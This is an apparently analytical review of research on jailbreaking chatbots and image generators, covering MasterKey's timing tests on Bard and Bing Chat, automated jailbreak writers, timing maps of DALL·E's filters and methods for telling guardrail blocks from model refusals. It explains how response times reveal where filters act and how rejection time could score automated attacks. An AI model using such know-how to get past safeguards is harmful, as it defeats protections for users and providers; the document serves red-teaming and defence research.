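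A brief model refusal can also explain the response times when the forbidden request came last, but only if the model handled the requests in order and stopped once it refused one. The model reads the whole prompt before it writes anything, so it could decline at once in either order, but the response times rule that out. It would have to complete the harmless request before declining the forbidden one in a short sentence. When the forbidden request came first, it would have to decline and leave the harmless one unanswered. Models can behave this way, but the published times don't show whether Bard and Bing Chat did.

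Streaming moderation can stop a forbidden answer only after the model has begun to write it, so this explanation also assumes that the model's own safety training had failed on most of the prompts. Deng and colleagues used templates that had succeeded on Bard and Bing Chat less than 1% of the time. They attributed the failures to filters, but a model that refused reliably would have produced the same results.

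The published results give the time of each reply but not its text, which would have helped show whether the model or a separate filter refused the request. When the forbidden request came last, a harmless answer followed by a refusal would mean the model had probably declined by itself, while a stock message in place of the whole reply would make a filter more likely.

The researchers could not have watched an answer being cut off on Bard. 9to5Google (2023) reported in late October that Bard originally showed responses only once they were complete and had just gained a setting to show them in real time. On Bing Chat, some users reported that a partly written answer had vanished from the screen and that the chatbot had then declined to continue. These reports are anecdotal, but they are more direct evidence of output filtering on Bing Chat than the response times are.

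In *An overview of the Gemini app*, which Google last updated in July 2024, Manyika and Hsiao write that Bard's successor drafts several versions of a response and runs a safety check on each before displaying the final one. This supports the conclusion that Google filtered outputs, but it sounds more like a check on finished drafts than streaming moderation. A check on finished drafts would produce quick refusals only if the drafts were short. The description is a year newer than the tests and doesn't exclude additional checks during generation, so it can't settle how Bard filtered outputs in 2023.

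Neither explanation fully accounts for Bing Chat's times. A straight line through its baseline averages implies a fixed overhead of about 6.7 seconds, so even a one-word reply should have taken nearly seven. When the forbidden request came first, replies took 4.4 to 4.9 seconds. Either the straight line is wrong for very short answers, or Bing Chat skipped some of its usual preparation for these replies. It may have skipped the web search, since it normally sent search results to the model along with the prompt. A prompt classifier that diverted the request before the search would save that time, but it should also have saved it when the forbidden request came last.

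### How to separate a filter from a short refusal

The most direct control is to run the same model with its filters switched on and off. If the sharp fall remains when the filters are off, the model itself causes it. Only the provider could have done this with Bard or Bing Chat, but the researchers could have built a test system from an open model and their own filter. They would then have known the right answer and could have measured how often their method found it.

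Deng and colleagues could have run a partial control without any special access. They had already timed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for calibration and found that both models explained their refusals in their own words. Running the paired prompts on these models would have shown how response times change when the model itself refuses. A fall similar to that in Bard and Bing Chat would have meant that the pattern isn't specific to filters. The lack of a fall would have been weaker evidence that it is, since OpenAI's models wrote longer refusals than Bard and Bing Chat.

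The researchers could also have timed harmless prompts that led to very short answers, to measure each service's minimum response time directly instead of extrapolating down from 50 tokens. Bing Chat's puzzling 4.4 seconds might then have been easy to interpret.

### Was the keyword test compared with the right baseline?

In the keyword test, response times rose from 3.7 to 11.9 seconds on Bard and from 12.6 to 22.1 seconds on Bing Chat. A short refusal cannot easily explain this rise. If the model had declined at once, response times would have been low at every length, as they were when the forbidden request came first. The meaning of the rise depends on what the researchers varied, which they describe inconsistently.

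Deng and colleagues write that they requested a 200-token answer and placed the prohibited word at a specified point, such as the 50th token. On this reading, the four lengths in the results are positions of the word. The 50-token row then compares an answer that should stop at its 50th token with an ordinary 50-token answer, which is the right baseline for keyword matching.

The paper's diagram instead shows the prohibited word halfway through the answer, and gives the expected time as the fixed overhead plus half the usual generation time. When they presented the work, Deng and colleagues also described the word as being in the middle of the response. On this reading, the four lengths are those of the whole answer, and a filter that stopped the answer at the word should have roughly halved the generation time.

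The two readings lead to opposite conclusions, as the results for 200 tokens show:

| Service | Expected if the word was at token 200 | Expected if the word was at token 100 | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bard | 10.5 s | 5.7 s | 11.9 s |
| Bing Chat | 20.2 s | 13.4 s | 22.1 s |

If the word was halfway through, the services wrote the complete answer without being stopped at the word, which would be evidence against immediate keyword matching. The paper describes the times as closely following the word's location, which favours the other reading. That reading is probably correct, but the conclusion depends on it.

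Suppose, then, that the lengths are positions. The increase in response time per token of position was 0.057 seconds on Bard and 0.064 on Bing Chat, close to the baseline figures of 0.047 and 0.068. With the word at the 50th token, Bard took 3.7 seconds, far less than the 10.5 seconds of an ordinary 200-token answer. Something seems to have ended the answers near the word. (The results for the 200th token add nothing, because the answer would have ended there anyway.)

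The statistical reasoning was still flawed. Keyword matching predicts that the times will equal the baseline, so the researchers treated the lack of a significant difference as support. By that reasoning, a small or noisy experiment would have supported the hypothesis even more. An equivalence test avoids this problem. The researchers would have set the largest difference they could tolerate in advance, perhaps one second, and then checked whether the data excluded anything larger. Bing Chat would have failed that test because its replies were 1.5 to 2.5 seconds slower than the baseline at every position.

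The delay could mean that the word appeared later than intended, since models often miss a requested length, as in the calibration. The service may also have taken longer to process the more complicated prompt, or the filter may have needed more text. At Bing Chat's speed, 1.5 to 2.5 seconds corresponds to 22 to 37 more tokens, about a sentence or two. By the researchers' own reasoning, a filter that needs this extra text is more likely to be analysing meaning than matching words.

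The instruction itself might also have shortened the answers, because a model told to put a word at the 50th token may treat that as the place to finish. Giving the same instruction with a harmless word would have tested this. If those answers continued to 200 tokens, the prohibited word must have caused the early stop, although the model itself, rather than a filter, could still have ended the answer there.

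The claim that the filters also analysed meaning has the least support. None of the three tests compared a forbidden answer that contained prohibited words with one that avoided them. The quick refusals when the forbidden request came first could have come from a keyword filter, a filter that analysed meaning, or the model itself.

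## From inferred filters to automatically written jailbreaks

Deng and colleagues concluded from the timing tests that a jailbreak for Bard or Bing Chat had to get the model to answer a forbidden question despite its safety training, and also get the answer past a filter that checked it during generation. Most existing jailbreaks got around only the safety training, because people had written them for ChatGPT. The researchers rewrote one of these ChatGPT jailbreaks by hand to get past the filter too. The new prompt worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat.

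Writing jailbreaks by hand is slow, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in the ones that worked. Two prompts based on the same idea could have opposite results. They therefore fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, to rewrite known jailbreaks while keeping their meaning. This further training used specialised examples, including their own hand-written prompt. They then tested rewritten prompts on the chatbots and rewarded the model most for those that worked on several services.

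### What MasterKey achieved

The main measure was the query success rate, the share of all test queries that produced forbidden content. As with the 85 known jailbreaks, the researchers counted any attempt to answer as a success, even if the answer was inaccurate.

The researchers started from their earlier results with those jailbreaks. For the main test, MasterKey wrote ten variants of each of the 85 jailbreaks. The researchers combined the resulting 850 prompts with 20 forbidden questions, making 17,000 queries per chatbot. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the original Vicuna rewrite the same 85 jailbreaks.

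| Chatbot attacked | Known prompts | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.12% | 32.74% | 43.71% |
| GPT-4 | 7.13% | 9.78% | 14.47% |
| Bard | 0.40% | 2.09% | 14.51% |
| Bing Chat | 0.63% | 1.53% | 13.63% |
| Average | 7.32% | 11.53% | 21.58% |

The average of 21.58% doesn't describe any of the four chatbots well, because GPT-3.5 was at about 43.7% and the other three averaged 14.2%. GPT-3.5 was also the easiest target to begin with.

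MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on the two OpenAI models. The rate rose 36-fold on Bard and 22-fold on Bing Chat, but these multiples exaggerate the change because the starting rates were so low. The largest gain in percentage points was on GPT-3.5.

The original Vicuna, which MasterKey was built on, averaged only 1.4%, well below the unaltered prompts. It sometimes followed an instruction in a jailbreak instead of rewriting the text. Training therefore made a large difference, regardless of how much the training examples drew on the timing tests.

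Deng and colleagues report that 26.05% of the generated prompts succeeded at least once. This must be an average over the services, since more than 43% of queries succeeded on GPT-3.5. If the 26.05% figure and the average query success rate come from the same queries, a prompt that worked at all on a service worked about 83% of the time there. Most prompts would then have either worked on nearly every question or failed on all of them. An attacker could try a batch of prompts, keep the few that worked and do much better than the average rate suggests.

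MasterKey was trained on the same 85 jailbreaks it later rewrote in the test, and it was rewarded for success on commercial chatbots. The researchers don't mention keeping any prompts or questions out of training for the final test, so the results may overstate how well the model would do with unfamiliar ones. They reviewed the answers in the first experiment by hand but don't explain how they judged the 272,000 in the second.

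They also ran a small test on Baidu's chatbot Ernie, with 20 of MasterKey's prompts and the 20 questions translated into Chinese. The success rate was 6.45%. The test had to be small because Ernie suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The researchers had not tried the known jailbreaks on Ernie, so there is no baseline for this rate. Still, some prompts worked in another language and on a chatbot whose defences nobody had probed by timing its responses.

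### What counts as a success

A stricter definition of success would probably have lowered all these rates. *JailMeter* (2026), which introduces a method for judging jailbreaks, counts an attack as successful only if the model understood the harmful intent and gave a complete answer. Only about 53% of the responses marked as successes by the judge in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, met this standard.

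Methods for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded are hard to rank. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of them, including those of HarmBench and JailMeter, on two sets of human-labelled responses. It found that HarmBench's judge agreed strongly with the human labels, and that another method, JADES, did best overall.

The scoring method can also raise a success rate. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026), in *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, ran 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate was 22.6% when they scored each response as a success or failure, and 52.7% when they weighted responses by severity and gave credit for partial leaks. The 22.6% is close to MasterKey's average, but the questions, attacks and scoring all differed, so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether chatbots have become safer since 2023.

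### How much did the timing tests contribute?

The timing tests seem to have helped most on Bard and Bing Chat, the two services whose filters the researchers had timed, where MasterKey made its largest relative gains. GPT-4's rewrites, made without instructions about those filters, succeeded only about 2% of the time on either service.

But MasterKey had several advantages over GPT-4 as a rewriter. It had been trained on jailbreaks and rewarded for successful ones, and its training examples included prompts designed to get past an output filter. Only the last advantage came from the timing tests, and the comparison can't separate its effect from those of the others. MasterKey also doubled the success rate on the OpenAI models, whose filters the researchers had not tried to infer, so training and rewards were probably responsible for much of that gain.

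Deng and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The version without the reward stage did worse than the full system, and the version without fine-tuning did worst. Neither version removed only the timing insight. Leaving out fine-tuning presumably removed the examples inspired by the timing tests, but it also removed everything else the model had learned about jailbreaks, so the study did not measure how much the timing tests contributed to the improvement.

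To measure whether knowing about the output filter mattered, the researchers could have trained a second model in the same way but without the examples designed for such a filter. If that model had done as well on the OpenAI chatbots but much worse on Bard and Bing Chat, the result would have shown that the knowledge mattered.

Even that experiment would have measured the value of knowing about the filter, not of discovering it through timing. An attacker could have guessed that a large company checked its chatbot's answers. Keyword matching would also have been an obvious guess, since it was a popular method, which is why the researchers tested for it. Trying a few prompts based on each plausible guess might have been quicker than timing hundreds of replies.

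Rewards could also have made the timing tests unnecessary, because a model that is rewarded whenever a prompt works on Bard can learn what gets past Bard's defences without anyone knowing what they are. However, this learning needs some successes to start from, and the known jailbreaks almost never worked on Bard. The hand-written prompt may have supplied the first successes. If so, the timing tests could have been important at the start, even if later improvement came mostly from the rewards.

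The researchers also noticed from reading the replies that Bard and Bing Chat tended to paraphrase a question before answering it. The paraphrase could itself trigger a block, so they took this into account in their prompt. The paraphrasing would also explain how a streaming filter could stop an answer within its first few words. This observation, which did not require any timing, may explain part of the prompt's success on these services.

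The prompt's success does not prove that the inferred filter existed, either. A prompt that hides forbidden content from a filter may also make the request harder for the model's safety training to recognise, so this prompt could have worked even if the short refusals in the timing tests had come from the models themselves.

### An independent test of the hand-written prompt

In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They could not get MasterKey's code, so they recreated it from the best template in the MasterKey paper. Their MasterKey results therefore apply to that template, not to the trained model that wrote variants.

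The template succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the older jailbreak it was based on. It did worse than the older jailbreak on six of the eight models. The exceptions were Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, where it succeeded 7% and 5% of the time and the older jailbreak almost never did. On both of these models, the template did much worse than asking the questions without a jailbreak, which worked 39% of the time, partly because the test included subjects that models often discuss freely, such as politics.

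A prompt designed to get past an output filter may well be harder for a model to follow, which would be a disadvantage where there is no filter. The results fit that explanation, but Chu and colleagues did not test Bard or Bing Chat, so the results can't show whether the changes helped on the services Deng's team made them for.

Their figures are some indirect evidence that Bard had extra protection. When they reached PaLM 2 through Google's API, the older jailbreak succeeded 88% of the time. Google was using the PaLM 2 family of models in Bard in mid-2023, yet Deng and colleagues found no existing jailbreak that worked consistently on Bard. The difference could be due to a filter around Bard's model, different safety training in the version Bard used, or the different questions and scoring in the two studies.

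### How automated was MasterKey?

MasterKey automated the rewriting of prompts, but people designed the timing tests, interpreted the results and chose how to respond to them. In their conference slides, Deng and colleagues state that they constructed the working jailbreaks manually and rewrote them to get past the filters. The trained model then produced variants. It received no response times, and its output led to no further timing tests.

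Tom's Hardware's *Researchers train AI chatbots to 'jailbreak' rival chatbots* reported that if a provider updated its chatbot, a new jailbreak could be applied automatically. This is partly plausible, because an attacker could repeat the reward stage after an update and train the model on whichever jailbreaks still worked. But if the provider had replaced its output filter with a different defence, someone would have to run and interpret the timing tests again. Deng and colleagues did not report testing MasterKey before and after an update.

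A fully automatic version would need to choose its own measurements, infer the defence from them, write prompts suited to that defence, and revise its inference when the prompts failed. MasterKey included parts of this process, but people connected them.

### Automated jailbreaking since 2023

Attackers no longer need to train a special model. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), four general-purpose reasoning models tried to jailbreak nine other models, with no human supervision after setup. The overall success rate was 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 out of 70, so it probably means that for each of 68 requests, at least one attacker succeeded, not that 97% of attempts worked.

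*AJF* (2025) describes a framework that, like MasterKey, assesses its target first. It assesses how well the target understands language rather than how it is defended, and adapts its prompts accordingly. The reported success rates were 98.9% on GPT-4o and 99.8% on GPT-4.1. Both models are now old, and these rates don't carry over to current services.

Another approach is to write prompts meant to get past every likely defence, without finding out which are active. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this with UniAttack in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, assuming that a service has an input filter, a safety-trained model and some control on its output. Across eight models, UniAttack's success rate was on average 64.63% to 248.82% higher than those of the methods they compared it with. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 20% to 40% would count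 as 100%.

UniAttack needed 1.01 to 2.81 queries on average to find a weakness, although its developers had already used queries to prepare and test its templates. A single timing comparison on Bing Chat could take from fewer than 20 requests to more than 100, depending on the difference in length. Wang and colleagues did not compare an attack that assumes every layer of defence is present with one fitted to a particular defence. If the two work about equally well, there is little reason to measure the defence first.

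Automated attack tools are now also available as commercial and open-source products. *GreyZone* (2026) describes a growing range of services for red-teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. Some follow workflows the customer configures, while at least one lets an autonomous agent carry out the attacks. In some services, the responses to earlier attempts can influence the next one.

### Has any system closed the loop?

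No published system appears to run the whole process automatically from response times, but several have automated parts of it using other evidence.

Some systems infer the defence without writing jailbreaks. Hackett and Garraghan automated telling a guardrail block from a model refusal, while Yang and colleagues automated identifying particular guardrails. Yang's team argues that an attacker who knows which guardrail is in use could choose attacks made for it. The attack in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) builds an imitation of a hidden guardrail from the service's responses to many requests.

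An earlier paper, *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Against Moderation Guardrails via Cipher Characters* (2024), trained a model to reproduce the scores of OpenAI's moderation tool and used it to help generate jailbreak prompts. But the researchers already knew which guardrail they were attacking and could obtain its scores directly, so they did not have to infer a hidden defence.

*SIR* (2026) comes closest to a closed loop. It attacks computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. After a batch of failed attacks, a language model identifies which defence blocked each one and at what step. It then proposes new strategies, which another model uses in the next round without a person intervening.

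However, SIR bases its diagnosis on logs of the agent's activity, including the agent's stated reasons for refusing. Someone attacking a commercial chatbot through its website has no comparable logs.

| System | What it infers about the target | Evidence | Writes attacks automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MasterKey | Where and how a filter acts | Response times, interpreted by people | Yes, but separately from the inference |
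| Hackett and Garraghan | Whether a guardrail or the model refused | Behaviour of the replies | No |
| *AJF* | How well the model understands language | The model's responses | Yes |
| UniAttack | Not which defences are active | None needed | Yes |
| *SIR* | Which defence blocked an attack | Internal activity logs | Yes, using the inference |

An automatic loop also depends on accurate feedback about whether its last attempt worked. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tested a defence that exploits this by answering suspected attacks with misleading text instead of a refusal. One attacker was PAIR, in which one model scores the target's replies and another uses the scores to improve the prompt. When the defence blocked its attempts, PAIR succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against each of two models. With misleading replies, it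 reported success on 43 and 47 of the 50, but none of those successes were real. For GPTFuzz, which makes random changes to existing jailbreaks, verified success fell from 20% to between 0% and 2%.

Similarly, a slow server or a long stretch of hidden reasoning could make a loop that used timing infer the wrong defence and write prompts for a filter that wasn't there. In MasterKey, people could at least notice when a measurement made no sense.

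## Timing analysis of the filters around DALL·E

MasterKey's researchers had only loose control over the length of a chatbot's answer, and they couldn't easily tell a filter's block from a short refusal by the model. Image generators avoid much of this trouble. In *Exposing the Guardrails*, Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used response times to map the filters around OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The researchers, from New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus, presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They don't cite MasterKey, so they probably reached the idea independently.

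### Why image generation suits the method

DALL·E 3 turns a prompt into a picture in several stages. A language model first rewrites the prompt to add detail. An encoder then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an image model uses the embedding to produce the picture. DALL·E 2 works similarly but has no rewriting stage. A provider can put a filter before or after any of these stages.

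The stages take very different amounts of time. Checking a prompt against a blocklist of forbidden words takes a fraction of a second. Rewriting the prompt takes a few seconds, and a complete request can take 15 seconds or more. If a service rejects a request after 12 seconds, it has probably generated an image and then blocked it.

A late rejection is also less ambiguous from an image model than from a chatbot, because an image model doesn't write refusals. The language model in DALL·E 3 can decline to rewrite a prompt, but only before image generation starts.

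The method needs filters that run at different stages. Villa and colleagues note that response times would be of little use against a system whose filters all run only after the output is finished. Their example is a language-model security contest in which every filter did this.

Generation time can vary too. Many image models start from random noise and refine it in steps, and a service can save time by reusing partly finished work from a similar earlier prompt. *Attacks on Approximate Caches in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that skipping even 10% of the steps clearly shortened the response. We don't know whether DALL·E used such a cache, but skipping 10% of the steps would not make a late rejection fast enough to look like a blocklist match.

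### Two speeds of rejection in DALL·E 2

For DALL·E 2, Villa and colleagues chose 25 words and names that the service always rejected, including names of political leaders, and altered the spelling of each. A simple blocklist would miss the altered versions, but a filter based on meaning might still catch them.

The researchers alternated between the original and altered spellings, so that changes in server load would affect both. They repeated each pair five times and took the median response time for each spelling. DALL·E 2 rejected all the original words within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected all the altered ones, but its response times were longer and varied much more, reaching about two seconds.

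A t-test, which is similar to MasterKey's z-tests, gave t(48) = -8.31. The 48 degrees of freedom fit a comparison of two groups of 25 medians, so each word counted once and repeated requests were not treated as independent evidence. The result implies that the group averages differed by about 2.35 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula used earlier for Bing Chat, three or four words per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

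The paper gives the total as 100 requests, but 25 pairs repeated five times would make 250. Villa and colleagues' *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (2025), which lets other researchers rerun a smaller version, lists 50 requests for five pairs, and at that rate the full experiment would also need 250. The discrepancy hardly matters to the conclusion, because if spelling had no effect on response time, the original would be faster in all 25 pairs only about once in 34 million experiments.

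This experiment had a kind of control that MasterKey's keyword test lacked. The two prompts in each pair were nearly identical and differed mainly in whether they would match an entry on a list. A cache of recent rejections can't easily explain the result, because it would also have made the repeated altered spellings fast.

The timings are therefore good evidence of two separate checks, one of them probably a blocklist. They don't prove that the slower check started after the faster one had finished. If DALL·E 2 had started both at once and returned the first rejection, the response times would have been much the same.

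The slower check's method is also uncertain. It evidently ran before image generation, since successful requests took roughly ten seconds or more. Villa and colleagues suggest that it compared the prompt's embedding with those of forbidden subjects, which would take longer than matching words, but a text classifier could cause the same delay.

### Early and late rejections in DALL·E 3

The researchers tested DALL·E 3 through OpenAI's API on a much larger scale. They combined 42 prompts, 27 languages and three ways of introducing the prompt, for a total of 3,402 requests. DALL·E 3 rejected nearly half of them, usually within five seconds. A small cluster of rejections came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful request.

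Villa and colleagues attribute the late cluster of rejections to a filter that examined the finished image. The cluster's timing supports this explanation, because server delays that held up a few early rejections would tend to spread them out rather than gather them just after the usual time for generating an image. However, the researchers call the increase slight, and they don't report how many rejections the cluster contained or test whether it could be due to chance.

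The fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds on DALL·E 3, compared with less than 0.14 seconds on DALL·E 2. The researchers suggest that DALL·E 3 may have rewritten every prompt before filtering it, or that its earliest filter may have been slower, but response times alone can't show which explanation is right.

They prefer the explanation that rewriting came first, partly because DALL·E 3 sometimes accepted a prompt it had previously rejected, or the reverse. A language model that rewrites the same prompt differently each time could cause this, but so could an image filter, because the image model produces a different picture each time. In the blog post *DALLE has surprising guardrails*, Draschner (2024) reported that DALL·E 3 blocked one harmless-sounding prompt about 40% of the time, and concluded that the filter acted after the image was generated. Inconsistent verdicts fit either explanation,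 so they don't help much in locating a filter.

The size of the late cluster probably depends on the prompts. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* reports that OpenAI tested 500 prompts meant to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT rejected 33.8% of them and the image component rejected 29.0%, so nearly half of the rejections came from the image component, which the article identifies as the filter on finished images. A tester who used only prompts that an early filter caught could miss the later one.

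### What ChatGPT's interface leaked

The most detailed measurements used data sent to the browser as well as response times. When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture, a language model rewrote the prompt, and OpenAI's server sent the new text to the user's browser as it was being written, although the page never displayed it. The server also sent DALL·E 3's internal error messages. By recording their own browser's traffic, the researchers could see when rewriting ended and image generation began. They reported the leak to OpenAI on October 19, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it three days later.

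Villa and colleagues first measured the rewriting and image-generation stages with harmless image captions from a public dataset. Over 362 runs, a threshold of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages' times with an F1 score of 0.99, misclassifying only five rewriting times.

The researchers consider response time an accurate source of feedback even with only black-box access, but the score doesn't establish that. The leak let them time each stage separately, while an ordinary user sees only the total. Suppose rewriting takes four seconds and a text filter rejects the new prompt a second later. The total of five seconds is over the threshold, even though the service never generated an image. A user without the leak would need a different threshold and would make more mistakes near it.

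Villa and colleagues suggest that an outsider could estimate the usual rewriting time separately and subtract it from the total. They expected this to be less precise and did not test it. The outsider would also have to repeat the estimate whenever OpenAI changed the language model, since models write at different speeds.

They then collected 40 errors, using prompts designed to provoke rejections. The errors were of three kinds:

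- **Content policy.** These came early, which suggests a filter that checked the text.
- **Rate limit.** These all came early too, as one would expect, because a service has no reason to generate an image before checking whether the user has exceeded a quota.
- **Problem generating images.** These all came after the 4.8-second threshold, and the researchers attribute them to a filter on the finished image.

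The interpretation of the late errors is plausible but incomplete. The internal message described an error during image generation and did not mention the content policy. A technical fault at that stage would also cause a late error. The researchers could have checked how often harmless prompts produced the same error, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

The wording of the errors may have been as informative as their timing. The internal messages included instructions for ChatGPT to mention "content policy" when explaining one type of error and "issues" when explaining the other. If ChatGPT followed these instructions, an ordinary user could often have distinguished the early errors from the late ones by reading the reply.

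### What comparisons between services added

Two different text filters can take the same time, so response times couldn't show whether DALL·E 3 had inherited its filters from DALL·E 2. To find out, the researchers sent the same 84 prompts to both. The two services disagreed on 19, with DALL·E 2 alone rejecting eight and DALL·E 3 alone rejecting 11.

Some of those disagreements could reflect DALL·E 3's inconsistent verdicts. Another possible explanation is that DALL·E 3 applied the old filters only after rewriting had made a prompt milder. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts from successful DALL·E 3 requests and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23. DALL·E 3 is therefore unlikely to have applied the full set of older filters to its rewritten prompts.

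A similar comparison with OpenAI's Moderation API, a public tool that scores text for harmful content, is less convincing. DALL·E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the tool had flagged and produced images from 11 flagged rewritten prompts. Villa and colleagues concluded that the tool did not appear to influence DALL·E 3's rejections.

However, in their own figures, DALL·E 3 rejected 344 of the 363 flagged prompts (95%), compared with 43% of the others. Since it didn't reject the remaining 19 flagged prompts, it can't simply block everything the public tool flags, but it could still use a related classifier, or the same one with a higher threshold. The association could also arise without any shared component, because any reasonable filter should reject more of the prompts that another filter flags as harmful.

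OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists among the model's safeguards classifiers "such as our existing Moderation API" that check messages between ChatGPT and its users. According to the card, safeguards sometimes differed between the API and ChatGPT. The researchers ran their comparison through the API about a year later, so both accounts may be correct.

### How well the evidence supports the architecture

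Villa and colleagues combined these results into a diagram with four positions for filters. They acknowledge that they could not observe any filter's exact mechanism, and they took some of the mechanisms they suggest from earlier research and OpenAI's system cards. The evidence for where the filters acted is stronger than the evidence for what kind they were.

| Inferred filter | Evidence for its position | Evidence for its type |
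| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that rewrites or refuses a prompt (DALL·E 3 only) | Strong, because the leak showed rewriting before image generation | Strong, because users could obtain the rewritten prompts |
| Check on the prompt's text | Strong for DALL·E 2; good for DALL·E 3, with help from the leak | Good for a blocklist in DALL·E 2; weak for DALL·E 3 |
| Check on the embedding | Moderate for DALL·E 2, as a second check before image generation; weak for DALL·E 3 | Weak in both, based mainly on what such systems commonly use |
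| Check on the finished image | Good for DALL·E 3, from late rejections through both the API and ChatGPT | Weak from timing alone |

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 system card, published a year before the researchers reported the leak, confirms much of the general picture. It describes refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers, blocklists, rewriting that removes the names of public figures, and classifiers for finished images, but doesn't give their exact order. The card is not fully independent confirmation of the researchers' diagram, because they used it to build the diagram. For DALL·E 3, the timing study mostly added evidence about the order of safeguards that OpenAI had already made public.

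Timing can miss a filter. Villa and colleagues contrast DALL·E 2's blocklist with DALL·E 3's use of a language model, but OpenAI says in the card that it maintained blocklists for DALL·E 3 as well. If a blocklist check came after rewriting, the fraction of a second it took would be too short to distinguish from the variation in rewriting times.

Timing analysis also misses any safeguard that changes a request without stopping it, because the user still receives an ordinary image after the usual wait. DALL·E 3's language model often rewrote harmful prompts to make them milder. Of 126 requests based on the English prompts, DALL·E 3 accepted 33, and rewriting reduced their harmfulness scores by a median of 84%. The researchers discovered this effect by comparing the text before and after rewriting.

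Another safeguard could make the timings harder to interpret. When a classifier detected a sexually suggestive image, OpenAI's system could generate a second one while steering away from such content. An acceptable image might therefore arrive unusually late, and a rejection after two attempts would take longer than a rejection after one. A tester who didn't know about the second attempt might mistake the extra delay for another filter.

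### Rejection time as a score for an attack

Normally, an attacker whose prompt is blocked learns only that it failed. Villa and colleagues point out that the time to rejection could also show roughly how many filters the prompt had passed. An automated attack could use the rejection time as a score, keeping only the changes that led to later rejections.

Such a score could help most when successes are rare, as they were for the known jailbreaks on Bard, because it could let a search make progress before its first success.

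The researchers proposed this use of rejection times but did not build an attack that relied on it. They cite SneakyPrompt, an earlier automated attack that used reinforcement learning and got past DALL·E 2's filters 57.15% of the time, but they did not test whether adding response times would have improved it. They also report several ways to get past DALL·E 3's filters by exploiting inconsistencies in how the system handled language, but none of these used rejection time as a score.

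A score based on response time would be coarse, because DALL·E 3's rejections fell into an early and a late group, and differences within each group mostly reflected server load or the length of the rewritten prompt. A prompt rejected after 13 seconds is no closer to success than one rejected after 12. An attack would need to sort response times into stages before scoring them, since rewarding every extra second would partly reward server load.

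A prompt may also pass more filters without getting closer to a forbidden image, because the attacker's changes, or DALL·E 3's rewriting, have removed the harmful content. The attack would still have to check what the final image showed. Inconsistent verdicts would add to the work, since a prompt that reached the image filter once might fail at an earlier stage the next time.

### What replaced DALL·E

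These findings describe systems that OpenAI has since retired. The company removed DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on May 12, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, and Notebookcheck reported that the last access through ChatGPT would end on August 30. The GPT Image models replaced DALL·E. OpenAI released the latest versions, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst and Flare, on November 4, according to its *Changelog*.

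OpenAI still filters in stages. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks a request before it reaches the image system. A separate safety model then examines the text and any images the user has supplied, and later examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Rejections could therefore still come early or late, although the safety model's reasoning may add a variable delay to both of its checks.

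The filters have changed more than their order has. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card had described the first check as a set of text classifiers rather than a language model. An attacker who had correctly inferred the order of the filters in April would probably still have been right in September, but preparations for a particular kind of classifier might no longer have worked.

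A timing analysis of a current model would need a new baseline. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers says that complex prompts can take up to two minutes. For the GPT Image models before version 2, it says generation time is proportional to the number of image tokens, which ranged from 272 for a low-quality square picture to 4,160 for a high-quality one. The gap between an early and a late rejection would depend heavily on such settings, so DALL·E 3's threshold of 4.8 seconds does not apply generally.

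Developers may no longer need to infer which stage blocked an image request, because OpenAI's error message can now include whether the block came from the input or the output, along with a broad category such as violence. OpenAI recommends that developers show users only a generic message, so people using someone else's app may still have only the delay as evidence. Researchers could also use the new labels to test the timing method directly, by guessing the stage of each block from its response time and comparing their guesses with the labels.

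## Telling a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal

Unlike DALL·E's image model, a chatbot's model can write refusals, and short ones can arrive almost as quickly as a guardrail's block. In July 2026, Hackett and Garraghan addressed this problem by combining response times with the wording of the replies and the technical data that accompanies them.

Their method is meant to detect whether a service has a guardrail, find out what kinds of content it covers, and attribute each later refusal to the guardrail or the model. Unlike MasterKey, it doesn't try to establish whether the guardrail checks prompts or answers.

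### Comparing a service with its own ordinary behaviour

The tester first sends ten harmless prompts on varied subjects, which should trigger neither a guardrail nor the model's safety training, and uses the replies as a baseline. The tester then sends three sets of ten malicious prompts: one of prompt injections (text that tries to override an application's instructions), one of jailbreaks and one of toxic content.

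Hackett and Garraghan designed their malicious prompts to trigger a guardrail without unnecessarily causing the model itself to refuse. MasterKey's tests did not include this precaution.

The tester records the HTTP status code and headers, the wording, and the timing of each reply. A status code other than 200 (success) or a header about filtering may indicate a guardrail. The wording can also indicate one, either because the reply mentions a block or because quite different requests receive the same sentence. The timing signals are the total response time and an estimate of the time per token.

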